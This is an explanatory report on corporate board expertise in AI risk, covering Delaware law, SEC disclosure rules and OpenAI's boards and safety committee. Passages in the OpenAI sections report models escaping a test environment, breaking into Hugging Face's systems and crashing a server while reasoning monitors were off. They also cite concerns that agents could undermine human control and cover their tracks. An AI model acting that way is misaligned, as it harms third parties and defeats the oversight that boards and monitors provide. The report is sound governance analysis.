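# Board expertise in AI risk and whether companies should disclose it

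## What boards do and what it means to disclose their skills

A board of directors appoints and oversees a company's chief executive and holds final legal responsibility for the company's affairs. Its directors meet a few times a year, and at most large American companies, most directors have no other job there. Whether they know enough about the business to oversee it is an old question in corporate governance. The question now matters for artificial intelligence too, because a small number of companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and largely decide for themselves when a model is safe to release. One proposal for making those decisions easier to trust would have the companies publish which skills in machine learning, safety and security their directors have and which their boards still seek.

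### The board and the managers

Managers run the company. At an AI developer, they hire the researchers, buy the computing power, decide what to train and design the safety tests. The board chooses the chief executive, approves the largest commitments and monitors the managers' performance. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* requires a corporation's business to be managed either by its board or under the board's direction. At almost every large company, the board takes the second role, exercising its authority mostly by choosing and supervising the people who run the company from day to day.

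That authority is only a default. A company's certificate of incorporation, its founding charter, can give some of the board's powers to somebody else, so you can't determine who controls a particular developer from the Delaware statute alone. The only qualification the statute sets for directors is that they be natural persons, though a company's charter or bylaws can add others. A developer's bylaws could, for example, require that two directors have worked in AI safety.

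Boards do much of their work in committees, small groups of directors with a defined job. The usual ones are the audit committee, which oversees the accounts, the compensation committee, which deals with executives' pay, and the nominating committee, which looks for new directors. Thompson, Halverstam and Cooper, in *Recent Developments for Directors*, report that nearly half of Fortune 100 boards have given oversight of AI to a specific committee. Committees' powers vary widely. A Delaware board may give a committee, even one with a single member, nearly all of its powers, except changing the bylaws and approving matters that the statute reserves for a shareholder vote. A board could lawfully use the name "safety committee" for one with full authority over releases or for one that only reads reports.

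An independent director is not an executive and has no material tie to the company beyond the board seat. A person can meet that test while knowing nothing about machine learning. In AI, it is somewhat harder to find directors who are both independent and expert, since many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for, invested in or sold services to the companies that build them. Debevoise's *Board Oversight of AI*, a law firm's note to its clients, lists such conflicts among the difficulties of recruiting an AI expert to a board.

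Outside directors also depend on the executives for nearly everything they know about the company, because they have no staff there. Executives set much of the agenda and commission the papers, and the engineers who run safety tests report to them. A test result usually passes through several summaries before it reaches a director, and some of those are written by people who want the product to ship. This can happen without bad faith, since a board that meets for a day each quarter cannot read everything a thousand engineers wrote in the meantime.

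### Relying on experts, and the duty to keep watch

Delaware law accepts this dependence and protects directors who act on it. Under section 141(e), a director is "fully protected" when relying in good faith on the company's records, or on information, opinions and reports from its officers, employees and board committees. The protection also covers reliance on outside experts if the director reasonably believes that the matter is within the expert's competence and the expert was selected with reasonable care. Uebler (2010) justifies the rule on practical grounds, since boards often have to rely on lawyers, economists, investment bankers and professors. H2O's *DGCL § 141(e) Reliance* (2023), a short note in an open law casebook, adds that the reliance must be reasonable as well as in good faith.

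Section 141(e) removes much of the legal pressure on boards to recruit AI specialists. A director who cannot read an evaluation report may rely on a head of safety who can, and Debevoise tells boards that they can rely on a chief technology officer. But the provision is a defence against personal liability, and it does not help a director notice that a report is wrong or omits a test. Those are the failures to worry about if the concern is harm to the public.

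Delaware law limits how passive a board may be. The limit goes back to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996), which arose from a suit to hold the directors of a health care company personally liable. Broadly, the duty that grew out of that decision requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting the company's central risks to them, and then not to ignore those reports. Plaintiffs rarely win on this ground, though shareholders of the aircraft maker Boeing did get such a claim past a motion to dismiss. The duty does not require anyone on the board to be competent to judge the reports. Courts also defer to business decisions made by a loyal and careful board, a principle that the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* presents as central to the state's corporate law.

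So a board with no AI expertise whatsoever can comply with Delaware law. Whether it can do its job is a separate matter.

### Expertise, advice, information and power

People discussing "board expertise" often conflate four things: directors' own expertise, the expertise they can get from advisers, the information that reaches them, and their power to act on it. A board can fail if it lacks any one of these.

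Take an invented developer, Larkfield, which plans to release a model on Thursday. Its engineers have found that over very long conversations the model gives working help with attacks on industrial control systems. The board ought to stop the release. Here are four ways it might not:

- No director has the expertise. The board receives the full test report, has an outside security laboratory on call, and must vote before any model goes out. The report mentions that the testers spent two days on the problem. A specialist would ask what two months might have turned up. Nobody asks, nobody calls the laboratory, and the board votes yes.
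- The board has no advisers of its own. One director, a former security researcher, reads the report and is alarmed. The head of research answers that the attacks would not work outside the laboratory. The director cannot rerun the tests alone and has nobody outside management to consult, so the other directors side with the head of research.
- The information does not arrive. The expert director, the outside laboratory and the vote are all in place. But the engineers filed the long-conversation test as exploratory, which means it did not count towards the company's thresholds, and the summary for the board reads "all required evaluations passed".
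- The board has no power over the decision. The directors know about the result, their advisers agree with them, and most of them want a delay. Under Larkfield's policy, though, the chief executive decides on releases and the board merely gets a briefing. Short of dismissing the chief executive over one product, there is no obvious step for the directors to take before Thursday.

The last case may look odd, given the authority that Delaware gives to boards. Unless Larkfield's charter provides otherwise, its directors could in principle meet on Wednesday night and block the model's release. But they have no settled place in the procedure, and directors seldom improvise one against the executives they chose. A board with approval power must consent before the company releases anything. A board with override power may stop or reverse what management has decided, but if it does nothing, a model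 that management has cleared is released. The value of override power therefore depends on whether the board gets information that would prompt it to act.

An expert director also has to persuade colleagues, because each director has only one vote. By default, a majority of a Delaware board makes a quorum and a majority of those present decides, so on a board of nine, five directors can meet and three can carry a motion. Debevoise worries about the opposite problem, that other directors will defer too much to a designated expert (a director whom the company publicly names as its expert in a field), challenge management less, and stop learning about AI themselves. Both problems seem real, and both are reasons to have more than one director who understands AI. Debevoise also argues that very few companies depend on AI so heavily that they need an expert on the board. That is a fair point about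 a retailer, but frontier developers are probably the clearest exception.

### What a company can disclose

A skills disclosure bears directly on only one of the four, the expertise of the directors. Even there, companies can reveal a lot or very little. Roughly from the least informative form to the most:

1. Biographies. Readers learn that a Larkfield director ran a software company for twelve years, and have to guess whether that experience is any use in judging a safety test.
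2. A skills matrix by named director, which is a table with the directors on one side, the skills on the other and a tick wherever a director has the skill. Readers can compare each tick with the director's career.
3. A matrix for the whole board, which starts from the skills that the company needs and shows how many directors have each of them, and how deeply. If it is honest, some rows may be nearly empty. An empty row is a collective gap, a skill that the board as a whole lacks however able its members are individually.
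4. A statement of target skills, meaning those the board wants but does not yet have, or wants more of.
5. An account of how the board assessed its gaps: who did the assessment, against what standard, on what evidence, and what the board means to do about the result.

The middle of this ranking is debatable. Readers cannot check a whole-board matrix that omits directors' names, and a company that wanted to be believed would publish both kinds. A matrix's usefulness also depends largely on how broad its categories are. Thompson and colleagues find that companies increasingly highlight "AI or technology proficiency" among their directors' qualifications. A tick under that heading could mean a career selling cloud software or one testing models for dangerous capabilities, which are very different qualifications for the vote at Larkfield.

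### What US rules already require

Companies listed on a US exchange must disclose some information about their directors' skills under Regulation S-K, the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC's) rulebook for disclosures outside the financial statements. They do so mainly in the proxy statement, the document they send shareholders before each vote. Item 401(e) requires a company to explain why it chose each director and nominee by citing that person's "specific experience, qualifications, attributes or skills" (quoted in National Law Review's *SEC Issues C&DI on Disclosure of Self-Identified Director Diversity Characteristics*). These explanations cover each person individually and don't list what the board as a whole lacks.

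Item 407(h) of the federal rules, published online in the eCFR's *Corporate governance*, requires a company to briefly describe its board's leadership structure and disclose the extent of the board's role in overseeing risk, such as how the board administers that function. A few general paragraphs can satisfy it. The item does not require a company to list the risks that reach the board, or an AI company to disclose who decides on releases.

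Other parts of Item 407 come closer to requiring disclosure of target skills. A company must describe any specific skills that its nominating committee believes one or more directors need, and how the committee identifies and evaluates candidates. It does not have to say whether the current board has those skills.

The SEC goes much further for accounting, where a listed company must disclose whether its audit committee includes at least one "financial expert". The company must name the expert and state whether that person is independent, or explain why it has none. The rule defines the expert by five attributes, including an understanding of accounting principles and experience with financial statements about as complex as the company's own. Under the rule, the designation does not add to the expert's liability or reduce any other director's duties. So US law already requires companies to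 disclose a gap in board expertise, and provides a definition and a safe harbour. But the rule covers only financial expertise, a field with long-established professional standards that AI safety does not yet have. The SEC also proposed requiring companies to disclose directors' cybersecurity expertise, but later dropped the proposal.

All these duties apply to "registrants", companies that have registered securities with the SEC. A private company has none of them, however large it is. But when it files to sell shares to the public, its prospectus must describe its directors and identify the independent ones.

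The SEC spent 2026 reviewing these rules. In January its chair, Atkins (2026), in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, invited comments on the rest of the regulation, beyond executive pay, with the aim of requiring only material information. Two proposals followed that touch on governance without reaching the disclosure of skills:

- In May the SEC proposed a lighter regime for about 80 per cent of public companies. According to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Filer Status Changes With Significant Executive Compensation Disclosure Implications*, it would cut pay disclosures and the compensation committee's report, which is part of Item 407. Newly listed companies of any size would get the lighter regime for at least five years, and that would include an AI developer with a very large flotation.
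- In November came the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), whose list of items to amend includes neither 401 nor 407.

By late November, the SEC had still not issued the proposal that could change Items 401(e) and 407(h). Holland & Knight's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2026) describes reforms of the business, risk and governance requirements as still "to follow", and in September National Law Review's *A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies* had named corporate governance as one potential topic. The SEC is more likely to narrow the two items than to expand them. A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) reports that Atkins wants to make materiality the only standard for disclosure and leave governance standards to the states, though the firm doubts that the changes will outlast the present administration.

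Shareholders may also lose their federal right to put proposals in a company's proxy statement, because in September the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8, which grants it. Thompson and colleagues note that AI-related proposals had been increasing, and that several had led companies to commit to stronger oversight and reporting despite modest support in the votes. If the SEC rescinds the rule, disclosure of board skills beyond the legal minimum will depend more on state law, companies' bylaws and what boards choose to publish.

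The questions to ask about any AI developer, then, are what it discloses about its directors' skills, whether and how it looks for gaps in the board as a whole, and who decides whether to release a finished model when somebody has doubts about it.

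## The people on OpenAI's board and the skills they brought

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has two boards, one for the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and one for OpenAI Group PBC, which builds and sells the models. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. The Foundation controls the Group, and its board appoints all of the Group's directors. Most of the people on one board also sit on the other. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board, oversees safety and security across both organisations and can halt a release.

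OpenAI publishes its directors' names and usually explains in a few paragraphs why each new director joined. From those announcements and some press reports, an outsider can work out roughly which skills the boards have, though it is much harder to tell which skills they lack.

### From the 2023 crisis to the present board

In November 2023 OpenAI had a single nonprofit board with six members. *Non-profit motives*, an article written within days of that month's crisis, lists three co-founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. The board dismissed Altman as chief executive, but OpenAI reinstated him within days. Of the six members, only D'Angelo kept a seat.

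The board lost most of its AI expertise with those departures. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the best-known researchers in machine learning, and Toner worked on AI policy. Their knowledge had not been enough, because the board lacked information about the company. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI Board of Directors* (2024) summarises the careers of the seven directors in place by March 2024. Bret Taylor, the chair, had been co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Larry Summers had been US Treasury secretary, Sue Desmond-Hellmann had run the Gates Foundation and Nicole Seligman had been Sony's general counsel. Fidji Simo ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart. D'Angelo remained, and Altman had regained his seat. None of the seven had made a career in machine-learning research or security, though they look like a capable board for a big consumer software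 company.

The board first addressed its lack of expertise by drawing on OpenAI's staff. In May 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced the SSC, with four directors (Taylor, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman) and five employees, including the chief scientist and the heads of security, preparedness and alignment science. Counting Altman, six of the nine members worked for the company whose safety they were reviewing. OpenAI also said it would consult outside experts, including the former cybersecurity officials Rob Joyce and John Carlin.

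OpenAI then added directors with relevant careers. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general and former director of the National Security Agency, joined the board in June 2024 and immediately became a member of the SSC. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined the board in August. OpenAI (2024) explicitly said it was adding "expertise in AI safety and alignment" with his appointment. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. Kolter also works on robustness, which is whether a model still behaves properly when given hostile or unusual inputs. In 2023 his team developed automated ways of finding inputs that get past a language model's safeguards. This experience is highly relevant for a director who has to judge whether a company's safeguards will hold.

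The next three appointees brought experience in finance. OpenAI said it chose Adebayo Ogunlesi in January 2025 for his expertise in "corporate finance, infrastructure investment and global market strategy", as quoted in Xinhua's *Adebayo Ogunlesi joins OpenAI's Board of Directors* (2025). In July 2026 David Vélez, founder of the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the American bank BNY, joined both boards. The OpenAI Foundation cited their experience of leading global institutions through technological change, their "disciplined governance" and their philanthropy. Vince had once been chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs, but that job was not about AI risk.

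Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, interprets the two bankers' appointment as preparation for selling shares to the public. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Vince will chair the audit committee. OpenAI seems to have found its financial expert well before the disclosure rule for listed companies applies to it. No comparable rule would have led it to look for a director with Kolter's expertise in AI risk.

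Two directors left the board. Simo had left by the restructuring in October 2025. Summers was still on the list of directors in Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long term AGI mission* that month, but not on the one The Information published in late November.

The restructuring created today's two boards. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, allowed it on conditions that included keeping the SSC's chair, Kolter, off the commercial company's board. Every other director then sat on both boards.

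Paul Christiano joined in September 2026. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and is an adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation said it chose him for his alignment research and his government work on safety and standards. His research includes foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they rate highly. Christiano sits on the Foundation's board and the SSC. He is only a non-voting observer on the commercial board, as Kolter is, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining both boards.

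Christiano's appointment may or may not have met another of the attorneys general's conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gave OpenAI a year to have "at least one current NFP director", besides the SSC's chair, serving only on the nonprofit's board. Read literally, that means someone who was already a director in October 2025, which Christiano was not. Delaware's version, in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), requires only two Foundation directors, including the chair, who do not serve on the commercial board, and Kolter and Christiano satisfy that. The wording matters a little because moving a sitting director off the commercial board would have reduced the number of people on both boards. The two bankers had already raised that number from seven to nine, and Christiano's appointment did not change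 it.

### Machine learning, safety and security on the three bodies

OpenAI's *Our structure* listed eight Foundation directors in June 2026. If nobody has left since, Vélez, Vince and Christiano bring the Foundation's board to eleven, of whom nine are also directors of the Group. Sorting them by the three skills gives this, with an asterisk wherever the entry rests on inference:

| Skill | Foundation board | Commercial board (voting directors) | SSC |
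|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Kolter, Christiano* | None evident* | Kolter, Christiano* |
| AI safety | Kolter, Christiano | None evident* | Kolter, Christiano |
| Security | Nakasone* | Nakasone* | Nakasone* |

Christiano's entry for machine learning is based on his alignment research, which required that expertise. Nakasone's entries are based on his career and on how quickly OpenAI put him on the SSC. His place in the last column also assumes that he has stayed on the committee since 2024.

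"None evident" is the least certain entry. It means that none of the nine has a known career in the field, and that OpenAI gave other reasons for choosing the three financiers. Altman has run an AI company for years, and Taylor and D'Angelo have led software companies. Any of them might understand an evaluation report well, but OpenAI has published nothing that shows whether they would.

Still, it is odd that the directors in the middle column, who oversee the business of one of the leading AI developers, include nobody whom OpenAI chose for knowing about AI safety. This is partly because the attorneys general set a condition that the chair of the safety committee be free of commercial duties, so the expert who held that post could not have a vote on the commercial board. OpenAI then gave its second expert no vote on that board either. The memorandum entitles Kolter, as the SSC's chair, to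 attend every meeting of the commercial board and its committees and to receive all the information that the board regularly gets, but as an observer he can speak and not vote. If the commercial board approves a budget that underfunds the safety teams, neither expert votes on it, unless the matter counts as one of safety and security and so comes before the SSC.

The other two bodies also have few people with the relevant skills. The security row lists only one person, a former head of an intelligence agency. That person probably knows a great deal about how states steal secrets, but may know much less about how to contain a swarm of AI agents inside a test environment, which is where OpenAI's security failed in 2026.

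### What OpenAI has not published

The announcements explain why a particular person is a good choice for the board. They do not describe the skills OpenAI was looking for, how it selected directors, or any assessment of the board as a whole.

Outsiders learned that OpenAI's board had wanted expertise in AI safety only when it appointed Kolter. In July 2024 they could not have known whether the directors thought they lacked that expertise or were content to rely on the staff, and they cannot know this about today's board either. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, covers dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, in cyber operations and in AI research itself. A skills matrix could start from those categories. Nakasone would cover cyber operations, and Kolter and Christiano would cover AI research. Desmond-Hellmann, a physician, is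 the most likely candidate for biology, but outsiders can only guess whether she or any other director could judge a test of a model's usefulness for making a pathogen. The directors may have considered this question and decided that advisers would be enough, in which case they could say so in a paragraph.

It is also unclear how OpenAI finds its directors. In 2023, according to *Non-profit motives*, the bylaws let a majority of the directors add or remove members, and the board answered only to itself. Nothing in California's memorandum gives anybody else a say in who joins the Foundation's board. The memorandum does require the commercial company to have a nominating and governance committee of independent directors, but the Foundation has the sole power to appoint that company's directors, so it isn't obvious how much the committee decides. Because OpenAI's directors choose their own colleagues,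 it is more important to know what they were looking for than it would be at an ordinary listed company, where shareholders can vote against a director whose selection makes no sense to them.

There is also no sign of a whole-board assessment like those that Australian and some European companies carry out, and the memorandum does not call for one. None of its 28 paragraphs requires directors to have any particular skill. The only training it requires is an annual course on fiduciary duties for people who sit on both boards.

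A share offering would normally require OpenAI to disclose some information about its directors' skills, and the company has begun the process. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reports that OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC in June 2026. In early October, SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date* said the statement had yet to be published. In November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*, OpenAI's president thought the company would probably be ready for a listing in 2027. There is therefore no public prospectus yet in which to look for the directors' skills.

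If OpenAI sold shares to the public, the company selling them would presumably be OpenAI Group PBC. A federal rule would require that company to explain the qualifications of its own directors, who include Vince and Vélez but not OpenAI's two safety experts, Kolter and Christiano. As written, the rule would let OpenAI leave out the experts' qualifications. OpenAI would still have good reasons to describe its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), since investors will want to know who can stop a product.

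A likelier place is the report on progress towards its mission that OpenAI must now publish at least once a year. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, listed what the first report should contain. It asked for fairly basic facts, including which directors OpenAI regards as independent, the standard it uses to decide, and who sits on the committees reserved for independent directors. The campaign also asked that the second Foundation-only director have expertise in overseeing the commercial company, including on safety and security. This was in effect a proposal for a target skill, and Christiano, who joined soon afterwards, fits it well.

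### Christiano's ties

Christiano also fits the usual description of an expert with a conflict of interest. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, so he would oversee work that grew out of his own, at a company where he presumably still has friends. The announcement does not mention whether he holds any OpenAI shares, an obvious question about a former employee.

Christiano also has a government post at CAISI, which evaluates frontier models, including for capabilities that bear on national security. He worked on those evaluations and is keeping his post. To address the conflict, he "will recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations" as a government adviser, according to a footnote to the Foundation's announcement.

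The recusal is broad, and it needs to be, because someone with a duty to OpenAI should not evaluate its models or its competitors'. But it keeps Christiano, one of the government's best-qualified evaluators, from the work he was best qualified to do. The footnote covers only his recusal at CAISI and leaves open whether he would step aside at OpenAI if, say, the SSC were discussing how to respond to a CAISI finding.

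In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that he did not think the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was on track to reduce the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three, but warned that these figures express his subjective beliefs and do not come from a precise model. He gave two main reasons for his concern. AI systems may soon do AI research without people, and so improve very fast. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to undermine human control and cover their tracks. Christiano's own best-known work is in reinforcement learning, so attachment to the method doesn't seem to have blinded him to its risks.

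Christiano's statement was more careful than the headline of Raj's article, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. Christiano described his joining as neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices in particular, and said that other members of the SSC, the board and the leadership were taking the issues seriously. He wrote that he joined because OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion.

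The events of that summer best illustrate the case for having such people on a board. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain's account, drawn largely from OpenAI's disclosures, describes several points at which a specialist might have objected. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The monitors that read the models' reasoning were not running on these evaluations. It is not public whether anyone told the SSC about any of this. If someone did, a director who had built such systems would have been far more likely than a lawyer or a banker to ask why the monitors were off.

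The members' own expertise matters more because the committee seems to have little help. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Inside Philanthropy reported in mid-2026 that the Foundation had not yet hired an executive director. Kolter and Christiano can at least interpret test results without help from the company's engineers.

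The opposing argument is that a person's ties can weaken this kind of challenge. As far as his biography shows, Kolter has never been an OpenAI employee, but when he joined the board he was also chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, an AI safety and security startup whose natural customers are companies like OpenAI. Such ties need not involve bad faith. People who have spent their careers in one small field share its assumptions about which problems are serious and which are normal bugs, and they know they will be working with one another for years. An adviser without a vote can also supply technical knowledge, so a critic might reasonably want independent generalists as directors and conflicted specialists in the room to answer their questions, much as most boards deal with lawyers.

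Another worry is that having a famous critic on the board makes OpenAI look safer whether or not anything changes. The Foundation used this in its announcement, calling Christiano "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate". Christiano himself said the world should judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, his appointment isn't evidence that OpenAI is safe, and he was right to say so before anyone could use it that way.

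The case for the experts looks stronger. Relying on advisers alone works only if generalist directors know what to ask, and in a field this new they often won't. Critics of OpenAI's board also complain most about non-technical ties. In KPBS's (2025) report on the restructuring, one critic wanted a safety committee free of "any pull toward profits", and Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest". These objections apply to the financiers at least as much as to the technical experts. Vélez and Vince run companies that, as Not For Private Gain points out, are significant enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website. A current commercial relationship seems a bigger threat to a director's judgement about delaying a product than a research job that ended in 2021.

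The board now has two experts with different ties, which also helps. Christiano has worked inside OpenAI and Kolter, it seems, has not, so they are less likely to share a blind spot picked up there. Christiano also has some leverage because he published his estimate of the danger when he joined. If he resigned, people would almost certainly ask what he had seen.

The directors' conflicts of interest remain, but disclosure would make them easier to tolerate. For each director, OpenAI could list financial interests in AI companies, past employment, and the matters from which the director will step aside, both at OpenAI and elsewhere. It could also publish the test it uses for independence. California's memorandum defines independent directors only for the commercial board, and lets that board decide which of its members qualify. The definition does not cover Kolter and Christiano, whose independence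 matters most for safety.

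## OpenAI's safety committee and its power to stop a release

Kolter and Christiano can question a release only if they learn about it in time, and they can stop it only if the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has the authority. Two former directors testified in the spring of 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman, that OpenAI's earlier board could not count on getting this information.

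### What the earlier board knew

Shivon Zilis was an OpenAI director when the company launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Field and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live, report her saying that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about a launch on that scale happening without anyone telling the directors beforehand. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, said more broadly in video testimony reported by Courthouse News that the directors "did not have a high degree of confidence that we were informed". This worried her more because she expected the stakes to rise.

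Both witnesses have reasons to see it this way. Zilis has worked at Musk's company Neuralink, and McCauley was defending her own decision to dismiss Altman. Still, their accounts agree, and the complaint is fairly modest. ChatGPT ran on a family of models that OpenAI was already selling, so the launch may not have looked like a safety decision to the people who made it. The board might well have approved it, but ChatGPT changed the company more than any other product has, and the directors had no chance to ask about it before the launch.

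Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, also contended that Altman had released a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Piedmont Exedra reports that Schizer, an expert witness on nonprofits, said a board cannot accept such conduct. But Schizer was there to explain what Molo's allegations would mean if Molo proved them, so his testimony is not evidence that Altman did this.

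OpenAI's main reply to the old board was its March 2024 summary of the law firm WilmerHale's review of Altman's dismissal. The firm found that trust between the board and Altman had broken down, and concluded that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. This only partly answers the former directors, since a board can lose trust in a chief executive because it keeps learning things late. The trial didn't settle the question either, because Musk's central claim was that OpenAI's leaders had enriched themselves at the expense of its charitable mission, and the directors' testimony was only supporting evidence. The jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he planned to appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

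### From advice to authority

When OpenAI set up the SSC in May 2024, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, the first of them due within 90 days. Altman sat on both the committee and the board, so he would have helped write the recommendations and then helped decide what to do about them.

The 90-day review led to changes in the SSC. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published that September, described it as an independent oversight committee of the board. Altman was no longer a member. Kolter became chair, and the other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Executives would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, and it would get regular reports on technical tests and on models after their release. It would also approve a new framework with criteria for deciding whether a model was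 ready to launch. OpenAI said the committee had already reviewed the safety assessment of o1, a model released that month.

The committee also gained a power to delay releases, but OpenAI described it ambiguously. The SSC would oversee launches "along with the full board", including having the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. That could mean that either body could order a delay, or that the committee needed the board's backing. The difference mattered because Altman still had a vote on the full board. In February 2025, OpenAI's report on its voluntary safety commitments attributed the authority to the SSC without mentioning the full board (OpenAI, 2025). Either the arrangement had changed or OpenAI had shortened its description.

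OpenAI's board passed a resolution on 15 September 2024 that sets out the safety committee's powers, presumably including any power to stop a release. OpenAI has never published the resolution.

These arrangements would probably have given the directors notice of ChatGPT. The promised briefings cover "major model releases", though, and management could have argued in 2022 that a chat window on top of an existing model was not one. The outcome would have depended on who decides what counts as major, which OpenAI has not explained.

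### The powers in the 2025 agreements

The restructuring of October 2025 created a new problem because the SSC belongs to the Foundation but the Group releases the models, and a committee of one corporation has no automatic authority over the managers of another. The attorneys general therefore wanted the committee's powers written down. In the memorandum with the California Attorney General, OpenAI agreed that the Foundation and the Group would sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions relating to safety and security. The Attorney General is entitled to a copy of the contract, but the public has not seen it.

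The memorandum also confirms that the SSC can require "mitigation measures", up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit the release. The thresholds are the levels of dangerous capability at which OpenAI's policy requires extra safeguards. They cover only a few dangers, and the clause lets the committee act on others. For example, a new model might be no better than its predecessor at biology or hacking, but regularly lie to users about what it has done in long tasks. Such a model might cross no threshold, but the committee could still stop its release.

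The list that Delaware's attorney general published includes a similar commitment, and Delaware News describes the committee there as "a critical decision maker" on safety and security. California's version says that the SSC "has and will continue to have" this authority, so the parties believed the committee already had it. OpenAI must give the California Attorney General advance notice of any material change to it. This makes it harder to weaken the committee quietly, but the notice requirement does not oblige OpenAI to get permission.

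A separate clause in the Group's certificate of incorporation, its founding charter, requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide safety and security issues. Directors of a PBC would normally balance its public purpose against shareholders' interests. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most work, benefits all of humanity. The same restriction applies to members of the SSC.

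Under this rule, a director may not argue that a month's delay would cost the company a billion dollars in sales. But the mission is broad enough to support many other arguments for releasing a model, such as that doctors need it or that a delay would let a less careful competitor take the lead. Some of these arguments will be sincere, and some will be motivated by the lost sales. An outsider, and perhaps even the director, would have trouble telling which.

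The rule also depends on what counts as a safety or security issue. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) takes the term to include everything the SSC decides, which would make it fairly broad. The campaign regretted that the rule does not clearly cover other matters where profit and mission can conflict, such as lobbying. It also pointed out that the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the SSC allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

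The last main condition required that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the SSC's chair, no longer sit on the commercial board. Christiano's appointment satisfies Delaware's wording but may not satisfy California's, which refers to a "current" director.

Even if both states accept the appointment, most of the committee may still sit on the commercial board, because only the chair has to stay off it. If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman have all remained on the SSC since 2024, three of its five members also direct the company whose products they may have to stop. They could then outvote Kolter and Christiano on a question of machine learning, though none of the three has worked in the field. OpenAI hasn't published the committee's voting rules, so the chair may be able to order a delay alone, but nothing in the two agreements suggests it.

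The three also depend on shareholders in a way that Kolter and Christiano do not. According to Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement, a two-thirds vote of the Group's shareholders can remove its directors, but no more than a third of them in any twelve months. Shareholders might use this vote to remove a director from the commercial board for blocking a lucrative product, but they could not remove that person from the SSC.

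### How a release decision works

OpenAI sets out its normal procedure in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its frontier safety framework. The framework deals with risks of "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For a new model, the procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Staff test the model's capabilities in three "Tracked Categories": biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. They run the tests during development and again before release. Each category has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk, for example by giving a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger.
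2. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, considers the results. It recommends what safeguards the model needs before OpenAI can deploy it. A High model needs them before release. A Critical one also needs them while OpenAI is still developing it.
3. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the SAG's recommendations.
4. The SSC "provides oversight of these decisions".

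Everyone involved before the fourth step works for OpenAI. The SAG's members may judge safety very well, but they are colleagues of the people who built the model, and leadership can overrule them. The SSC is therefore the framework's only independent check, and it normally gets involved after management has reached a decision.

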